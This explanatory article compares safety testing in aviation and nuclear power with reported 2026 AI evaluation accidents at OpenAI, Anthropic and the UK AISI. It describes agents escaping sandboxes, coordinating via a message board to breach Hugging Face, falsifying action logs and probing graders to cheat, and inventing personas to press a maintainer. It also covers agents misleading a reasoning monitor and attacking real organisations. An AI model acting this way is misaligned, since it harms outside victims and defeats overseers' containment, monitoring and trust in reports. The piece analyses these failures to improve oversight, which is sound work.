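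**Confidential reporting.** On 1 December 1974, the crew of an airliner bound for Dulles Airport, near Washington, misunderstood their instructions, descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had misunderstood the same instructions and narrowly missed the ground. That airline had warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach pilots at other airlines.

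The FAA set up a system for reporting such close calls, but pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could suspend their licences. So in 1976 the FAA handed the system to NASA, which had no power over pilots. NASA's staff remove names and other identifying details. The FAA generally waives penalties for people who report an unintentional violation within ten days, though not for crimes or accidents. The reports partly address the problem of hindsight, because they record mistakes and ignored warnings that did not end in disaster.

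Because reporting is voluntary, the system cannot show how often something happens. Someone must also act on the reports. In November 2018, after the first 737 MAX crash, American pilots used the system to complain about how little information was in Boeing's manuals, but the aircraft kept flying until the second crash.

Fear can keep people quiet even inside a regulator. In a draft survey that the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure obtained, 34 percent of the FAA safety staff who responded gave fear of retribution as one reason employees don't report safety problems. Nearly half thought safety concerns would go unaddressed.

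South Korea's nuclear regulator, the NSSC, pays people for reporting others' violations. It gave one informant 5.12 million won for revealing that radiation had escaped after someone disconnected a safety lock on an access door. Payment may encourage people who would otherwise see no point in coming forward, but it cannot protect them from colleagues who guess who they are.

**Some regulators can order a shutdown.** In May 2013 the NSSC ordered two reactors with the forged cables to shut down and kept two others from starting. With the reactors idle, the government expected a capacity of only about 77,000 MW against summer demand of 79,000 MW. The regulator kept to its decision, and three of the reactors restarted only after workers replaced the cabling.

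The same regulator had not noticed the forgeries until the tip-off. It could not safely rely on outside certifiers either, since a later government audit found that six government-approved certifiers had skipped required tests and made up results, according to Eco-Business' *Audit finds fake certificates for parts in nuclear plants*. Firms that test nuclear equipment now need accreditation from a public agency under the regulator. Andrews-Speed doubts that the wider reforms went far enough. Since 2013 the regulator's chair has held a lower rank, and the regulator cannot issue regulations without the approval of other ministries.

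A regulator may also have the power to stop something and not use it. In December 2018, FAA staff estimated that without a fix, the 737 MAX could have about 15 more fatal crashes over the fleet's lifetime. The agency let the plane keep flying while Boeing worked on a fix. It grounded the plane three days after the second crash, after China, the European Union and Canada had already done so.

A tester may also go ahead after a regulator has refused permission. In December 2020 the FAA refused to let SpaceX exceed the legal limit on risk to the public in a test flight of Starship, its largest rocket. SpaceX launched anyway. The FAA then suspended tests at the site that might endanger the public until it had approved corrective measures. But it let SpaceX conduct the investigation, and SpaceX flew the next prototype less than two months after the violation.

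### What each kind of evidence justifies

A single accident justifies an investigation, and often a pause in tests of the same kind until the cause is known. It seldom justifies replacing the testers. After the Crew Dragon explosion, for example, replacing SpaceX's engineers would have removed the people who had just learned about the fault.

A pattern of ignored alarms, improvised changes or repeated failures is a reason to restrict what the testers may do, even if they have been truthful. The supervisors on Deepwater Horizon seem to have believed their explanation for the pressure reading, so criteria set in advance would have helped more than a demand for more honesty. If a tester keeps ignoring such criteria, someone else should run the tests or have the authority to stop them.

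A concealed result calls for a different remedy because it casts doubt on past tests. South Korea had to recheck about 240,000 documents, most of them genuine. Better training would not have helped there or at Celotex, where staff already knew how to get a wall through a fire test. The Grenfell inquiry recommended that manufacturers give a new construction regulator the full testing history of any product they want certified, including failed tests. Under such a rule, a company could still choose its laboratory, but omitting a failed test would be illegal.

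## What went wrong during AI safety tests in 2026?

OpenAI's staff had at least three chances to stop the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. A team noticed strange behaviour in May, responders traced an alert to the evaluation in June, and the agents disabled one of the company's servers in early July. After OpenAI disclosed the breach, Anthropic searched its records and found that its models had also broken into real systems. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) then caught agents acting against real people during one of its tests.

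### How OpenAI's evaluation reached Hugging Face

Several of OpenAI's choices made the agents harder to control. It switched off its product filters for ExploitGym, the hacking evaluation, and let some agents reason for far longer than its products allow. It tested a version of its commercial model GPT-5.6 Sol, as well as an internal research model that it had trained to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, each supposed to work alone.

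The warning signs began during training in May, when agents started leaving notes for one another on the internal server that supplied them with software. By 26 May some had used the server to reach the internet without permission. An OpenAI team saw both the notes and the internet access at about that time. OpenAI later acknowledged that it had trained the research model while agents could use the server in both ways.

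On 26 June, agents working on ExploitGym took control of the same server. A monitoring tool raised an alert the next day. The responders traced the activity to ExploitGym and saw that agents were using the server as a message board and as a way into the rest of the network. The staff on call still advised that the run did not need to stop.

The responders understood quite well what the agents were doing. OpenAI has since begun to define which behaviours staff must escalate and who may halt an evaluation, which suggests that the responders had no rule that such behaviour must end a test.

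The agents' heavy use of the server made it fail late on 4 July. The next day, responders found that someone had gained administrator access to it, and they took it offline. They blocked the vulnerability, reported it to the software's maker and rebuilt the server. But the leaders of the response did not understand the importance of the message board, which their responders had identified eight days earlier.

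OpenAI resumed its hacking evaluations on 7 July, and early on 8 July agents were on the internet again. The company had fixed a flaw in its software without dealing with the agents' tendency to look for such flaws, so restarting within two days was a poor decision even without hindsight.

After getting past their containment, the agents broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. They ran commands on 41 of the units that process datasets for its users and gained administrator control of part of its live system. They took passwords and other credentials, some internal data and four private collections of code. They also altered some private code, but the change never reached a product. In the process, they misused an account at another company and a customer's application running on Modal, a cloud computing service. OpenAI found no effect on its own customers' data.

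Hugging Face detected the intrusion first and announced it on 16 July, without knowing who was responsible. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer to ask whether OpenAI's data was safe.

On 19 July, OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert about agents attacking the company's own systems. That activity had played no part in the breach, so OpenAI discovered its role partly by luck. The next day, its investigators found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored, and the two companies realised they were probably investigating the same attack. Hugging Face might soon have made the connection anyway, because its own investigation had found the name of an OpenAI server. OpenAI told the public on 21 July, a day after it made the connection but 24 days after the first alert.

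### What the agents were after

METR sent two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research to OpenAI for six days in all. They studied about 1,300 records of agents' actions and reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files from the message board. They found that roughly 1,200 agents had communicated there and about 700 of them had joined the attack.

Most of the agents that looked for a way to cheat had received an impossible task by mistake. ExploitGym contains 898 tasks, and OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of them. These unsolved tasks made up 22 percent of the evaluation but 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore more than 40 times as likely to be discussed there as a solved one.

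OpenAI described the attack as an attempt to find the answers, but METR concluded that its main purpose was to learn how OpenAI scored the evaluation. The agents had worked out how to produce the answers within hours of setting up the message board, but they assumed that the scoring program would read the record of their work and reject any answer obtained by cheating. Hundreds of them attacked a company to look for clues about this check. As METR understands it, OpenAI had not built such a check, and the agents could have submitted their answers without the attack. Many noted in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their task.

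The agents also tried to falsify the records of their own actions. METR found small successful falsifications in about 7 percent of the records it checked. OpenAI reported that none of the attempts it observed had changed the logs that its graders and monitors use. The two statements are hard to reconcile, though they may refer to different logs. The discrepancy matters because both investigations relied heavily on such records.

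In its report, METR described limits on its independence. It took no payment, but it used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report, though METR stated that nothing important to its conclusions was missing, apart from exceptions it marked. METR stood by its findings but admitted that the risk of discouraging other companies from inviting outsiders in had influenced some of its wording.

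OpenAI and METR both provided evidence about the agents' behaviour, but OpenAI's response to the warnings was outside METR's remit, so the account of what the staff knew and decided comes from OpenAI alone. The most damaging parts of that account, such as the advice of 27 June, are probably reliable because OpenAI had no reason to invent them.

### Anthropic's review

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own hacking evaluations for similar behaviour. Anthropic began the search on 23 July, stopped all its hacking evaluations the same day, and had found three accidents by 24 July. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that all three happened in test environments run by a contractor, Irregular. Anthropic's instructions told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but because of a misunderstanding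 between the two companies, the models did have access.

The models then attacked three real organisations:

- **A company with the same name as the fictional target.** In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 broke into its systems and obtained credentials and access to several hundred rows of data. In September, Anthropic added that the model had deleted records, which the July report had not mentioned.
- **A security company.** Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to the security company, and the model used credentials from it to get further into the company's systems. The public software library's own security system removed the package.
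- **A company the model found by searching online.** An internal research model scanned about 9,000 possible targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

Anthropic notified Irregular and the organisations on 27 July and published its findings three days later. By then it had reached two of the organisations, and neither had noticed the intrusion.

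The review covered 141,006 runs and found three accidents, or about one per 47,000 runs. The accidents involved six runs, or about one in 23,500. These figures accurately describe what Anthropic found, but they are a poor estimate of how likely its models are to attack outsiders.

The biggest problem with the reported rate is its denominator. Anthropic counted runs in which Claude could have obtained internet access, rather than runs in which it had an open connection and a reason to use it. If only 1,000 of the runs had an open connection, for example, six harmful ones would be 0.6 percent, about 140 times the reported rate.

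A search can also overlook accidents. Anthropic used AI agents to choose which records to examine, and the agents missed a group of runs that had internet access. In August, staff collecting records for METR found a fourth accident in that group, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into outside systems in January.

Anthropic then scanned about 481 million records, many of them unrelated to hacking. An automatic filter picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. This search found the same four accidents and nothing else as serious. That is fairly reassuring about familiar kinds of accidents, but weaker evidence about other kinds, because a model's reasoning can mislead the AI that reviews it. When Anthropic tested one type of monitor on the Mythos 5 case, the model's repeated statements that it was in a simulation led the monitor to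 conclude that nothing real was at stake.

### Agents with permission to use the internet

AISI deliberately gave its agents internet access so that they could download tools and so that the test would resemble the situation of a capable human attacker. It also arranged for the developers' hacking filters to be switched off.

AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of one evaluation with seven models. In ten of these runs, between 25 and 28 July, agents took 19 actions against real people or organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

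In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. It invented several people and used them to press the maintainer to accept the code. When someone challenged the proposal, the agent edited its earlier messages to make them look harmless. The maintainer refused the code. Another agent left public messages offering to cooperate with others working on the same task, and later agents found and reused what it had left.

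AISI's security staff noticed unusual data leaving a test system on the morning of 28 July and stopped every run within about an hour. They found no evidence of resulting harm, but AISI conceded that several cases had come close to causing it, and that avoiding it had depended on alert people rather than technical barriers.

Ten runs in 122 is about 8 percent, nearly 2,000 times the rate in Anthropic's review. AISI's evaluation gave every agent an open connection, while most of Anthropic's hacking evaluations were sealed, and the tasks and models also differed, so the gap doesn't measure how careless AISI was. But it does show that Anthropic's figure is weak evidence of what these models do once they can reach the outside world.

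AISI admitted that it had judged open internet access acceptable for earlier models and had not reconsidered quickly enough as models improved. OpenAI had disclosed its accident four days before the first of these actions, which gave AISI a strong reason to reconsider. AISI later scanned about 40,000 older evaluation records for behaviour it might have missed, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*.

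### The lesser cases of October

On 9 October, Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), which describes further cases from its evaluations and its staff's use of Claude. In these cases, models ran commands on a server they should not have used, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, or got around restrictions on data and web access. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state or local government agencies. Anthropic briefed the White House, told the agencies, and judged the real-world effect minimal.

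At least one of the agencies, the Philadelphia police, was unhappy. In July, a small model called Claude Haiku 4.5 sent them a false tip about an unsolved murder, Fortune reported in October. The police site marked the tip as spam, so it probably wasted little time, but the police called the two months it took to detect and report the mistake unacceptable.

Anthropic then cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations. Europa Press' *Anthropic desconecta de internet sus evaluaciones de IA* (2026) reports that the suspension will last until the company can guarantee control of its agents. Less than six weeks earlier, Anthropic's new rules had made sealed environments the default but still allowed exceptions.

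### Who noticed, and how long the public waited

| Accident | Who noticed first | From first intrusion or attempt to public disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face | Hugging Face | 10 days |
| Anthropic's first three cases | Anthropic, after OpenAI's disclosure | At least three months for the earliest |
| Anthropic's fourth case | Anthropic, while preparing records for METR | More than seven months |
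| AISI's evaluation | AISI's security staff | 10 days |

The long delays at Anthropic happened almost entirely because it had not looked for the cases. It published the first three within a week of finding them. It might never have found them if OpenAI had stayed silent, and a developer that has not searched its records will appear to have a cleaner history than Anthropic. Anthropic urged other companies to do similar reviews.

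The first public explanation also needed correcting. In July, Anthropic wrote that its accidents were closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models, and that the models had arguably been reasonable to think they were in a simulation. It was somewhat reassured that the internal research model had stopped on its own.

By September, Anthropic had withdrawn much of this. It concluded that the models had tended to dismiss evidence that the internet was real, and had been willing to do harm to complete a narrow task. When researchers restarted the research model from earlier points in its run, it usually kept attacking, so its decision to stop may have been luck. The company admitted that it had relied too heavily on what Claude wrote about its own beliefs, partly because it wanted to publish quickly.

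### Poor containment or badly trained models?

The dispute over these accidents is mainly about whether testers neglected basic security or developers trained models that behave badly. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts* blames the chain of companies that supply evaluations. One contractor built the environments where all four of Anthropic's accidents happened, so the article attributes them to a single faulty supplier rather than to four separate model failures.

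There is plenty of evidence that the companies neglected precautions. Nobody had verified that Irregular's environment was sealed or watched the runs closely enough to notice that it was not. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) admits that the company had largely relied on a single layer of defence. In the spring the company had moved about 150 product engineers to security and related work, but that effort had overlooked evaluations, especially those run by outside partners. OpenAI had let many agents share one login to a server, then restarted its tests days after the agents had taken over that server.

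Poor containment explains how the agents could reach outsiders, but not why they attacked them. AISI ran seven models under broadly similar conditions. Mythos 5 acted against outsiders in nine of its 43 runs, or 21 percent, and GPT-5.6 Sol in one of 35. The other five models did so in none of their 44 runs. Some of those five may not have been capable enough to try, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of training. But a difference this large must come mostly from the models, since the internet was equally open to all of them.

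Anthropic's experiments support the same conclusion. The company rebuilt the situation in which Mythos 5 had published the malicious package, and the model took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time. Two newer models did so about 30 percent of the time. When researchers edited the record to make it clearer that the internet was real, Mythos 5 mostly carried on, stopping only when the evidence was unmistakable.

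The role of training is clearest at OpenAI. Its models learn partly by trial and error, with a reward for each success. OpenAI found that some of them had earned rewards by copying hidden answers or tampering with the computers they were using. The tampering became more common during one of the training runs behind the research model.

Anthropic tested the same idea by training a model on 80 exercises that rewarded cheating. After this training, the model would attack outside systems in simulations to succeed at a task. Anthropic's released models did not behave as badly in the same simulations. The company could not find a single cause in training for what Mythos 5 had done.

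Faulty tests also contributed, and neither side of the dispute gives them enough attention. OpenAI's agents had impossible tasks. AISI misconfigured some of its instructions, which led agents to conclude wrongly that they could succeed only by going beyond the exercise. At Anthropic, models turned to real companies after failing to reach their intended targets. These mistakes do not explain all the misbehavior, because some of AISI's agents misbehaved even when they had everything they needed. But checking that a test has a solution is ordinary quality control and costs far less than retraining a model.

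The models' instructions also mattered. OpenAI found in early experiments that its models were over 100 times less likely to break into other systems when they ran with the instructions and software used in its products. In Anthropic's four accidents, none of the instructions specified which systems the model could attack.

Most plausibly, training determined how readily an agent would attack an outsider, and containment determined whether it could. The distinction makes little difference to OpenAI's responsibility, since the company both trained the models and ran the test environment. It matters more for AISI, which had no part in training Mythos 5 and could control only the test conditions.

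### What the testers changed

OpenAI shut down the evaluation on 20 July and stopped all work with the research model on 25 July. It now bars its riskiest tests from reaching the internet, even indirectly, and puts two independent barriers between them and the internet. It is also extending automated monitoring of models' written reasoning to its training and evaluations. Staff who receive a serious alert are supposed to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is false. That rule would very probably have stopped the run on 27 June.

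OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. The estimate is plausible, but this was not a hard test, because the company already knew what it was looking for. The monitor that Mythos 5 misled also worked by reading a model's reasoning.

Anthropic paused outside testers' hacking evaluations of its unreleased models, then resumed them under new rules. Before each test, testers must check that the environment is sealed and that the task has a solution. They must tell the model what it is not allowed to do, rather than that something is impossible, and they must monitor each run live. Anthropic follows the same rules in its own tests and has added a program that can block a suspicious action before it takes effect.

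AISI made similar changes. It now requires evaluators to justify giving a model internet access and is building monitoring that can intervene during a run. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), published in October alongside an independent report, confirms that open internet access is no longer standard in AISI's hacking tests.

All three concentrated on containment and monitoring, and the two developers also changed how they train their models. None gave up testing models without their filters.

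### California's lawsuit

The Record reported in August that the accidents raised questions about legal liability and about when companies must disclose such events. California sued OpenAI on 16 November over the attack on Hugging Face. According to the Los Angeles Times, the state alleges that OpenAI endangered the public and that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards.

The warnings of May and June are the obvious evidence for that allegation. In its defence, OpenAI can point out that the agents used previously unknown flaws, and that it knows of no earlier unauthorised attack by a group of AI agents. In early December the suit was less than three weeks old, so no trial had tested either argument.

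## How closely do the AI accidents resemble Chernobyl?

In its technical report, OpenAI attributed the attack on Hugging Face to "a rare and unexpected confluence of events": impossible tasks, models that kept working for a very long time, and messages that drew other agents in. The Soviet delegation in Vienna had similarly explained Chernobyl as an "extremely improbable combination" of rule violations.

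Both combinations were more probable than they sound. An RBMK could reach the same dangerous state without anyone breaking a rule. At OpenAI, no model had ever solved about a fifth of the evaluation's tasks, the company had trained its research model to persist, and agents had been leaving one another messages since May. But OpenAI disclosed those early warnings in the same report, five weeks after it announced the breach, whereas the Soviet delegation did not mention the flaw in the control rods.

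Five features of the Chernobyl test seem to recur in the AI accidents, though they did not always cause the same damage. The last column is mostly about OpenAI, whose accident is the best documented.

| Feature | Is the likeness real? | Part in the Chernobyl explosion | Part in the AI accidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protections removed for the test | Yes | Little or none | Large |
| Early warnings discounted | Yes, very close | Large | Large |
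| Test continued in changed conditions | Yes | Large | Large |
| Hazard poorly understood by those running the test | Partly | Large | Large at Anthropic, smaller at OpenAI |
| Test treated as routine | Yes | Possible | Unclear |

### The five likenesses

The most noticeable resemblance is that both cases lacked protections, but this mattered much more in the AI case. Isolating the reactor's emergency cooling did not contribute to the explosion at Chernobyl. OpenAI's products, by contrast, can use auto-review, in which a second model checks an agent's riskier actions before they take effect. When OpenAI tested auto-review on records of the attack, it found that the system would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each record.

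OpenAI and the Chernobyl staff can both fairly be criticized for removing more protection than their tests required. OpenAI had a good reason to switch off its hacking filters, which would have blocked the evaluation, but less reason to do without any check on where the agents directed their attacks. A reviewer that stopped only actions against outside systems need not have spoiled the measurement. At Chernobyl, the staff left the emergency cooling isolated for 11 hours, which INSAG considered unnecessary.

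The handling of early warnings is the closest match. INSAG listed the Leningrad accident, the discovery at Ignalina and a 1982 fuel failure at Chernobyl's own Unit 1 as signs of major weaknesses in RBMK reactors, but the industry made very limited changes in response. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* describes a similar delay at OpenAI, where a team saw in late May that models were reaching the internet, more than six weeks before the break-in.

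Both organisations also made partial repairs. In 1984 the Soviet designers proposed a limit on raised control rods, but it would have been too weak even if the plants had adopted it. OpenAI closed the hole its agents had used, but the agents found another within about a day of the restart.

The warnings at OpenAI may have begun even earlier. The computer scientist Cal Newport cites Financial Times reporting that people had warned the company its training methods could lead to a "breakaway hacking incident", and that staff were "unsurprised" when one happened. This account is second-hand and relies on unnamed staff, so it deserves less weight than the alerts OpenAI has acknowledged. To judge the responders of 27 June fairly, an outsider would also need to know how many similar alerts had been false alarms.

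Conditions changed during both tests. INSAG thought the Chernobyl staff should have stopped when they could not reach the planned power. In *When the sandbox won't hold* (Ramesh, 2026), Daniel Alabi, an engineer at the University of Illinois, applied the same principle to OpenAI. Alabi thought the company had relied on a judgement it made at the start, although a long-running AI task creates new risks as it goes on. After each change, testers should ask again what the model can do, which tools it should have and whether to continue.

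The reactor operators had less than an hour between the fall in power and the start of the test. OpenAI had six weeks between the first unauthorised internet access it observed and the restart on 7 July, which makes its decision harder to excuse. Unlike the night shift at Chernobyl, OpenAI did pause its evaluations in early July, investigate, and formally approve the restart, but its checks during the pause were inadequate.

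The AISI accident involved a slower change. The institute kept its rules on internet access while the models it tested became more capable.

The testers differed more in how well they understood the hazard. At low power, the Chernobyl operators had only detectors outside the core, which could not show how power was distributed inside it. INSAG wrote that they had to rely mainly on "experience and intuition". OpenAI's staff also lacked a clear view of what was happening. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), the company's monitoring did not alert the researchers running the evaluation. But those researchers knew they were testing the ability to hack, so they understood the general danger better than the Chernobyl operators understood theirs.

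Anthropic's accidents match Chernobyl better on this point. Its staff believed the test environment was sealed, much as the operators believed the scram button was safe. But Anthropic could have discovered its mistake by trying to open a web page from inside the environment, while the operators had no practical way to find the fault in the rods.

OpenAI's report calls the July evaluation "routine testing", which recalls the "electrical test" at Chernobyl. Calling the Chernobyl test electrical kept its plan away from outside reviewers. OpenAI did not need a regulator's approval, so calling its evaluation routine did not bypass one, but it may have affected how closely people watched. Newport points out that evaluations like ExploitGym are meant to run without people guiding the agents, whereas a reactor test has a crew at the controls throughout.

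### A hazard that looks for a way out

Unlike a reactor, an AI agent can search for weaknesses in its containment, so a sandbox flaw that no ordinary program would ever hit by accident can still matter. OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents at once. If each agent independently had a 1 in 10,000 chance of finding a usable flaw, 10,000 agents would have a 63 percent chance of finding at least one, and 30,000 would have a 95 percent chance.

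Once one agent had succeeded, it could tell the others, and later agents could use what it had left behind. On 19 July, agents running on a different internal model used keys and code that earlier agents had left on OpenAI's server to regain administrator access. This makes the danger claim stronger for AI agents than for reactors, at least when testers run many capable agents in a shared environment.

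An agent may also notice that it is being tested, and this can distort the results in either direction. If a model behaves well because it expects someone to check, the result will be too reassuring. A model may also behave worse because it thinks the situation is simulated, as Anthropic's models did when they treated real companies as part of a simulation. Reactor testers do not have this problem, because a reactor has the same physics in a test as in ordinary operation.

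At OpenAI, agents tried to influence how the evaluation would judge them. At least a fifth of the agents whose records METR studied showed a clear interest in tampering with the record of their actions. In the cases METR saw, their target was an automatic scoring program rather than people. AISI had separately found that every model it tested sometimes cheated on its hacking evaluations, as Axios reported in July. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to cheat in 12.6 percent of runs and Claude Mythos Preview in 7.8 percent. Models often failed to admit it when questioned, so an honest tester can publish a misleading result without knowing it.

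AI agents are easier to study than reactors in one respect, because many of the agents wrote down what they were trying to do and METR could read their reasoning. Investigators of Chernobyl had to infer the cause from damaged equipment, incomplete data and rough models. This advantage will last only as long as the written reasoning is legible and reasonably faithful to what the model does.

### Who knew, and who could have acted

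The RBMK's designers knew about the flaw in the control rods more than two years before the explosion. AI developers often cannot predict how a new model will behave, and OpenAI has not said that it expected hundreds of agents to organise an attack. This difference favours the AI companies on honesty, because nobody can conceal a danger they have not found. It helps them less on competence, because a developer that knows its models are unpredictable can plan for surprises without predicting each one.

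Testing is also more valuable to AI developers than it was to the Soviet engineers. The engineers could have corrected the control rods without another test, because they already had the results they needed. An AI developer that cancels an evaluation may never learn what its model can do.

Responsibility was more divided at Chernobyl, where the operators did not know what the reactor's designers knew. OpenAI designed and trained the models, built the test environment, ran the evaluation and wrote the main account of what went wrong. Information was easier to share within one company, so OpenAI has less excuse for failing to act on it. OpenAI also has a conflict of interest, because its findings about the model and the test reflect on its own work.

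Cancelling the rundown test or the evaluation would not have removed the hazard, since Unit 4 would still have had its faulty rods and OpenAI's models would still have been able to hack. But a developer can also deal with a dangerous model by taking it out of use. In July, OpenAI stopped using the research model and moved its files into restricted storage, which reduced the danger from that model more than another evaluation could have.

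### What the limited harm means

The AI accidents were far less harmful than Chernobyl. According to the World Nuclear Association's *Chernobyl Accident 1986*, two workers died on the night of the explosion and 28 more people died of acute radiation sickness within weeks. The association, which represents the nuclear industry, also counts about 5,000 cases of thyroid cancer, 15 of them fatal. Other estimates of the eventual death toll are much higher. The agents of 2026 stole data and credentials, damaged some records and gave several organisations a lot of work, but nobody is known to have been hurt.

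This is a good reason not to use Chernobyl as a measure of what AI testing has done so far, but it is weaker evidence about what such testing could do. METR found that a large share of the agents on the message board, including the main coordinators of the attack, stopped at about the same time early on 12 July. It thinks some outside process probably ended their runs. Hugging Face did not lock out the remaining agents until the next day, so the attack shrank partly for reasons unrelated to anyone's defences.

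The agents were also looking for clues about scoring, not trying to cause damage. METR's remit did not cover whether they would have done worse in other circumstances. On the blog Planned Obsolescence, one of its investigators called the accident a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get".

Newport took the opposite view in the weeks after the breach. He argued that the system had done what it was built to do, that OpenAI had been sloppy, and that most people had little to worry about. His charge of sloppiness has held up well. But he wrote before METR described the message board, and he described a program carrying out one odd plan, which does not fit an attack in which about 700 agents cooperated.

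The Leningrad accident of 1975 destroyed a single fuel channel, and it now looks important mainly because of what happened at Chernobyl in 1986. A small accident can reveal a defect that could cause a much worse one. But many small accidents lead to nothing, and the amount of harm alone doesn't show which kind an accident is.

### Four conclusions about AI testing

OpenAI defends such evaluations as necessary for designing safeguards before release. That is a strong argument for testing GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model. But METR estimated that about 95 percent of the agents in the attack ran on the research model, which OpenAI never intended to release. Testing it may still have been useful, because some staff used it internally and later products might share its abilities. The benefit to the public was less direct, though, so exposing outsiders to the risk is harder to justify.

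Eliezer Yudkowsky is much more pessimistic, and thinks AI companies fall short of even Chernobyl's standard of safety. *The Tale of Chicago Pile-1*, from the material accompanying his book with Nate Soares, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, explains why he cares more about understanding than about visible precautions.

In December 1942, the physicist Enrico Fermi started up the first nuclear reactor beneath the stands of a sports ground in Chicago. It had no containment building, and one of its control rods was a wooden plank with a sheet of cadmium nailed to it. Fermi predicted which movement of the rod would make the reaction grow without levelling off. He raised *k*, the number of new fissions per fission, to about 1.0006. Delayed neutrons kept the growth slow at that level, but at a *k* of about 1.0065 the reaction would have grown out of control. Fermi's reaction doubled every two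 minutes for 28 minutes, growing about 16,000-fold, before he shut it down.

The passage accepts that Fermi could have been wrong. In 1954 the Castle Bravo bomb test released three times the expected energy because its designers had misunderstood one of the materials. The passage mainly argues that Fermi's team survived because they knew the physics, and that nobody understands AI nearly as well. It concludes that inspectors and better procedures cannot make AI development safe, and that companies should stop.

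The claim about how little developers understand is hard to dispute after 2026. But Chernobyl only partly supports the lesson from Chicago, because the RBMK's designers knew about its main defects and nobody explained them to the operators in a form they could use. The people running a test need that understanding too, and getting it to them requires some of the procedures that the passage treats as secondary.

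The comparison of rules supports Yudkowsky more. The Chernobyl operators had a written minimum for the ORM, even if they broke it. In June 2026, OpenAI's responders apparently had no comparable rule for stopping an evaluation. The company has since introduced one, so the comparison now reflects less badly on OpenAI.

Bhardwaj and David Robinson, a former OpenAI employee, think the nuclear industry offers a model. Bhardwaj describes AI companies as hostages of one another, because one firm's recklessness puts pressure on the rest and a disaster could discredit them all. He thinks government regulation is still essential, but wants companies to act before it arrives. American utilities did something similar after Three Mile Island, when they founded an institute to inspect one another's plants.

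Robinson now criticises a system he helped to build, having led the drafting of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on dangerous capabilities, and overseen safety reports for 12 model launches. Japan Today's *AI needs safety layers like nuclear plants* summarises his October essay in The Atlantic, in which he blamed the summer's mistakes on "the speed and flexibility with which people operate". He wants redundant safeguards and careful planning so that an ordinary human error cannot lead to disaster.

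Extra layers of protection would probably have helped in July, but they are most useful when designed so that the failure of one does not weaken another. OpenAI's agents got out through the package server that was partly meant to keep them off the public internet. Similarly, the Chernobyl operators most probably set off the explosion with the shutdown system.

Competition is another obstacle. Justin Cappos, a computer scientist quoted in NYU's *What Went Wrong*, said that companies have little incentive to impose safety controls on themselves if their rivals do not. Joint rules like those Bhardwaj proposes could ease that problem. Shortly before Japan Today's article appeared, leading AI executives committed at the White House to internal controls and outside analysts as an alternative to government rules. The American nuclear industry never had that choice, because it inspected itself in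 addition to being overseen by a regulator that could close a plant.

In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, a 2025 paper mainly about military AI, Khlaaf and Myers West object to companies deciding how much risk is acceptable. They draw on Chauncey Starr, an engineer who helped develop nuclear risk analysis. Starr thought experts should estimate risks but, in a democracy, should not be the ones to decide whether to accept them. For nuclear power he recommended an upper limit of about 100 deaths a year per million people, roughly the risk people accept in daily life. Khlaaf and Myers West argue that elected representatives and regulators settled such limits for nuclear power, while AI companies set their own and use words like "safety" more loosely than engineers do. They call this "safety revisionism".

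In its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI commits to "halt further development" if a model reaches a level of danger it calls Critical, until it has worked out adequate safeguards. One sign of that level is the ability to devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a general goal. Experts quoted in Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has already blown past its own internal red lines* (2026) thought the July attack might qualify. OpenAI both wrote the definition and decides whether a model has met it. European law requires leading developers to adopt a policy of this sort, but OpenAI committed to this particular limit voluntarily.

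Public limits are an improvement only if someone enforces them. The Soviet Union had official safety rules for reactors, but its regulator approved Unit 4, whose design broke them. Khlaaf and Myers West's case therefore depends on an independent regulator as well as a democratic decision about risk.

### Who should investigate AI accidents?

Alan Chan, a researcher at the think tank GovAI, told reporters in September, "We can't trust them completely to tell us about the safety of models." According to *'We can't trust them completely'* (Gioino, 2026), he was talking about AI companies in general, and his reason was practical, that their published tests may not reflect how they actually use the models. Chan is not hostile to the industry, and had just written a paper with OpenAI's chief scientist and one of Anthropic's founders.

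METR's investigation was the most serious attempt to check a company's account, but OpenAI restricted it heavily. OpenAI set the dates the investigation covered, and the two organisations agreed on seven questions. The questions did not cover how the behaviour had arisen in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, or how well OpenAI's safeguards worked. METR could not run the research model, which OpenAI said its own researchers could not access either.

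METR had too much material to read in full, so it relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to review it, a model that had taken part in the attack. METR found that Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent whose record it was reading, and could not rule out that Sol had deliberately misled it. Chan called the AI tools used to review the records "super, super unreliable".

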